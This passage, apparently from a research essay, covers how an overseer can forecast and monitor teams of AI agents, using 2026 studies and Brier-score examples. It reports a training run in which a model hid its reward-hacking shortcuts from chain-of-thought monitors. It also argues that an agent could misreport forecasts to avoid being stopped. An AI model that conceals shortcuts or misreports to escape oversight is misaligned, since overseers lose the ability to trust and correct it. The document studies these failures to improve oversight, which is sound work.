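| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

A forecast based on the single-agent result would have been 59 percentage points too optimistic about whether the Mythos team's program would treat a given sepsis patient. That error alone adds 0.35 to the Brier loss, more than the entire loss from a 50/50 forecast. Measuring the gap between the team and the single agent on the news task wouldn't have helped, because Mythos had the smallest gap there.

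Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each group member leaves a problem for someone else. Team members usually kept to their assigned parts. Compared with single agents, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or fix the problem when they did notice.

The researchers tested this explanation by comparing the gap in safety scores before and after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams before the adjustment and 4 points higher after it. The three behaviours account statistically for 84 per cent of the gap. For the news recommender, Opus 4.7 was the only model with which they consistently explained part of the gap.

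This result doesn't show that an overseer could have predicted the failures, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the three behaviours from the transcripts after learning how each run had ended. Hindsight may have influenced its judgements, even though it had to quote evidence for each one. But the explanation suggests that an overseer should look for cases where nobody has tested the whole program, which it can detect from all the logs but no coder can detect from its own.

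An overseer also needs to know how a team divides responsibility. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program raised the average sepsis score by 26 points, with the same models and task. Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, so an overseer can't assume a team with more reviews is safer.

Paliskara and colleagues found other group effects among agents that served different users. In one environment, where researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, increasing the group size from four to sixteen reduced the proportion of agents that ever acted from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. A forecaster who had watched only groups of four would expect far too much activity in groups of sixteen.

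Agents also sometimes failed to act when they had the necessary facts. In another environment, patients' agents tried to book urgent appointments at a full clinic, and each patient's details arrived over several calls. In 57 per cent of the cases where Opus 5 teams missed a patient's deadline, the agent responsible had all the facts about the patient's urgency. An overseer who assumed that a fully informed agent would make the booking would have been wrong in those cases.

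A single agent that served every user did better than the teams in all four environments, though some instructions closed or reversed the gap. In the computing-budget environment, for example, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result with Opus 5, while teams that could communicate achieved 30 per cent. The single agent made the decisions itself, so its success supports central coordination but doesn't show that an overseer's forecasts would be accurate.

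Groups can also get a poor result when every member responds sensibly to the same evidence. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that choose between two services. Service A can complete six jobs and service B two. After a shared report that A is working again, each agent has a reason to choose A. If all nine do so, they complete six jobs and leave B idle. If each agent independently chose A with probability 0.81, they would complete 7.29 jobs on average.

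An overseer could know that each of nine agents has an 81 per cent chance of choosing A and still badly misjudge the group. The chance that all nine choose A is only 15 per cent if they choose independently, but 81 per cent if they are copies of a model that always make the same choice. Tests of one agent can't distinguish these cases.

### Asking agents about themselves and their partners

An overseer could ask the agents what they expect to happen, but their answers may have little connection with what they do. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 Llama-3.3-70B agents in a game that 764 people had also played. Each player chose one of nine places to look for food, and places with more food carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. Each pair went to the midpoint of their two choices, shared the result, and then divided the credit or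 blame.

People and agents both claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests when choosing a place showed less of this bias (a correlation of −0.25). Among agents the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04 after the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. Even at −0.15, agents' reports about responsibility explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in how much weight they gave their partners. Okada and colleagues therefore warn against relying on such reports for oversight. They tested one model, which is now old, and asked about responsibility rather than future moves.

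The agents' choices moved closer together, much as people's did. But people responded about five times as strongly as agents to the distance from their partner's choice, and only people clearly adjusted to their partner's latest move. An overseer that used a model of human compromise could therefore predict the average result correctly but get an agent's next choice wrong.

An agent may also have a reason to misreport. Suppose the overseer ends a negotiation whenever an agent says it has less than a 50 per cent chance of conceding, and training rewards the agent for both accurate forecasts and completed negotiations. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of conceding that reports 50 per cent loses, on average, only 16 per cent of the maximum reward for a forecast. If the chance to continue is worth more than that, the agent does better by misreporting, even under a proper scoring rule.

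Agents also forecast their partners from a limited view. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates to the kitchen. One agent controlled a robot and the other a simulated person. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and in the basic version each saw only the objects in its own field of view.

In some versions, an agent could see what its partner was doing when they were in the same room, which reduced wasted effort for all four models. Letting agents in the same room pool their knowledge of where objects were cut the time needed by up to 25 per cent. But when agents had to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own, the success rate fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. The longer prompt, which also described the actions the partner could take,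 could explain some of this drop.

Missing information doesn't explain all the wrong predictions, because the two Llama models named the wrong type of action more than half the time even with complete knowledge of the house and its objects. They still did better than chance, since a random guess among the 9 or 14 types would have been wrong about nine times in ten. Some correct answers came from recognising what the partner was already doing, which is easier than anticipating a new action.

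Being asked to forecast sometimes seemed to improve people's play, as in Rutström and Wilcox's experiment, but these agents did worse when they had to forecast as well as act. An overseer can avoid this by asking a copy of the agent, with the same context, for the forecast while the original continues its work.

### Explaining a failure is different from predicting one

After a failure, somebody will probably ask the overseer which agent caused it. Psychologists have long described an actor-observer asymmetry, in which people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances but other people's failures on those people. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in language models.

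They used GPT-5.1 to write 200 accounts of failures that had no definite cause. For example, a program might have timed out because the server was slow or because an agent had chosen bad settings. Each model judged every account twice, once as the agent that had done the work and once as an outside reviewer, and had to blame either the agent or its circumstances. In half the accounts, one agent had planned the work and another had carried it out. Changing only the role changed the model's answer in 26 to 39 per cent of these cases.

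| Model | Blamed the agent when playing that agent | Blamed the agent as a reviewer | Answer changed with the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 65% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 56% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% | 62% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35% | 61% | 32% |

Random inconsistency can't explain this pattern, because it would change answers in both directions about equally often, and 23 of GPT-5.1's 26 changes were in the expected direction. But these cases had no right answer, so we can't tell whether the models were too lenient as agents or too harsh as reviewers. An overseer built from such a model would be biased even with no stake in the result.

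The other 100 accounts described failures between a person and an agent. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in 94 of these whichever role it played, and changed its answer with its role in only 6. That consistency could be another bias, in favour of the person.

An overseer can be biased about blame and still forecast well. In the two-agent example, suppose a flexible agent and a firm one fail to reach a deal. One overseer blames the firm agent and another blames the client who instructed it. Both may have forecast a 9 per cent chance of a deal, and so have the same Brier loss. Their disagreement matters only if someone is about to change the client or the agent, because the two overseers would then expect different results.

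Li and colleagues also built tasks in which the cause of a failure was known. A program retrieved evidence, and a language model used it to answer a question. A failure was outside the model's control if the necessary evidence was missing, and was the model's own if it had the evidence and still answered wrongly.

In a test set of 1,147 questions about financial reports, 277 lacked the necessary evidence, and the answering model got another 483 wrong despite having it. Anyone who knows only that 760 answers failed can forecast that about 66 per cent of similar ones will fail, but predicting the effect of a repair requires knowing the causes. A perfect answering model would still fail on the 24 per cent of questions that lacked evidence, so an overseer who blamed every failure on the original model would expect far too much from replacing it.

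Models often misidentified the cause. The next table compares ordinary prompting with a small model that Li and colleagues trained to write the explanation its role suggests, check it against the evidence, and reach a conclusion. The last two rows are calculated from the number of cases of each kind.

| Method | Financial questions | Database questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, various open models | 43–55% | 33–56% |
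| Model trained to reconcile the two roles | 71% | 61% |
| The most common label every time, all cases | 42% | 65% |
| The most common label every time, failures only | 64% | 77% |

The last two rows are needed because the cases included correct answers as well as failures. However accuracy was calculated, the trained model beat a constant answer on the financial questions, but no method did on the database questions. Training clearly worked better than ordinary prompts, but a percentage correct means little unless it is compared with a constant answer's score. The models that diagnosed failures were fairly small, so the strongest current models may do better.

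### When acting on a forecast changes the record

An overseer learns from past records what warning signs look like. If a developer then penalises those signs, agents may stop producing them but continue the behaviour that the signs used to reveal.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The run wasn't part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts, or reward hacking, became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

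In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. Google treats this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

To see what this does to a forecast, suppose that at first 20 per cent of solutions contain a shortcut and the model never mentions one that it didn't take. An overseer who reads reasoning with no mention of a shortcut should then put the chance of one at

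0.20 × 0.112 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.112) = 2.7 per cent.

If shortcuts become 26 per cent more common and the model leaves 36.4 per cent of them unmentioned, then when it mentions none, there is a 10.9 per cent chance that it took one. An overseer who relied on the old records would underestimate this risk by a factor of four. Someone who only counted mentions would also wrongly conclude that shortcuts had become rarer.

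This is a reason to keep giving the overseer the agents' written reasoning and to avoid training against that reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that a model detected reward hacking far better when it could read an agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. This worked even when the monitor was weaker than the agent, as with GPT-4o monitoring o3-mini. Detecting reward hacking is easier than predicting it, but a plan the agent writes before acting could help with both.

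Stopping a run also prevents anyone from learning whether it would have caused harm. Suppose an overseer estimates that each of 100 runs has an 80 per cent chance of causing harm, and stops them all. Nobody learns whether the correct figure was 80 per cent or 30. Recording the stopped runs as harmless would give each forecast a squared error of 0.64, even if every estimate was right. Leaving them out would score the overseer only on the runs it considered safe.

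Unlike human negotiators, software agents can be copied, which gives developers a way to avoid this problem. A developer can stop all 100 runs, choose ten at random, and let copies of them continue in an environment disconnected from real systems. Each of the ten results then counts ten times in the overseer's score. If the true rate is 80 per cent, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 30 per cent. The method works only if the copies face the same situation as the originals, including the other agents' replies.

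### Choosing an overseer's inputs

The main things an overseer needs from the agents are their current instructions, their reasoning, and the text in each agent's context when it acts. A log of sent messages can't replace that text. Agents' own forecasts can also be useful, especially about their next move. The overseer should compare those forecasts with what the agents did and correct for any consistent bias.

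The overseer should give most weight to records of earlier runs by whole teams with the same structure and size. Results for a single agent are a reasonable starting point when nothing else exists, but the sepsis task shows how wrong they can be. The overseer should also track facts about the team as a whole, such as how many agents have acted and whether anyone has tested the combined work. The counting rules and fitted programs that predict individual players from their past moves can provide another forecast.

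Simulations are most useful when a team is new and has no track record. The developer can copy the whole team and run it many times from the current position. This resembles Green's simulated interactions, except that copies of the agents themselves play the roles. Running too few simulations is seldom the main source of error. With 30 independent runs, random variation in the share of runs that produce an outcome adds at most 0.25/30, or about 0.008, to the expected Brier loss. Systematic errors can add much more, as they can in simulations of people.

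A developer can decide which inputs to keep by removing one at a time and measuring the overseer's loss on new cases. If the loss doesn't rise when the agents' forecasts are removed, those forecasts add no useful information beyond what is in the logs.

### Scoring the overseer

An overseer's loss means little by itself, because some outcomes are easy to predict. In the two-agent example, each of these baselines answers a different question:

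| Baseline forecast of a deal | Expected loss | What a lower loss would show |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent every time | 0.25 | The overseer knows something about the outcome |
| The usual rate, 25 per cent | 0.1875 | It can tell one negotiation from another |
| One agent's forecast | 0.1475 | Its record is worth more than the agent's private knowledge |
| Both agents' honest forecasts of their own moves, multiplied together | 0.0819 | It knows something the agents could not have reported |

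An overseer with a loss of 0.18 would easily beat the 50/50 forecast but would have learned almost nothing from the logs. An overseer with a loss of 0.0819 would have made full use of the instructions, but a developer could have got the same result by asking two honest agents.

To test whether the role itself matters, the developer can have one copy of a model negotiate and another copy only watch. Each copy forecasts from one agent's log and then from both logs. If only the available logs matter, both copies should have a loss of 0.1475 with one log and 0.0819 with two. Seeing the other side's instruction could change how the participant negotiates, so its forecast from both logs should come from a duplicate that makes no further moves.

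About 33 negotiations should be enough to test this, because the overseer with both logs is expected to beat a single agent by 0.066 per negotiation, which would equal two standard errors at that sample size. If the advantage were only 0.01 and the outcomes were close to 50/50, reaching two standard errors would take about 400 negotiations. The test should cover many kinds of task, because repeating the news task with Mythos Preview would measure a small gap more precisely but miss the 59-point gap on the sepsis task.
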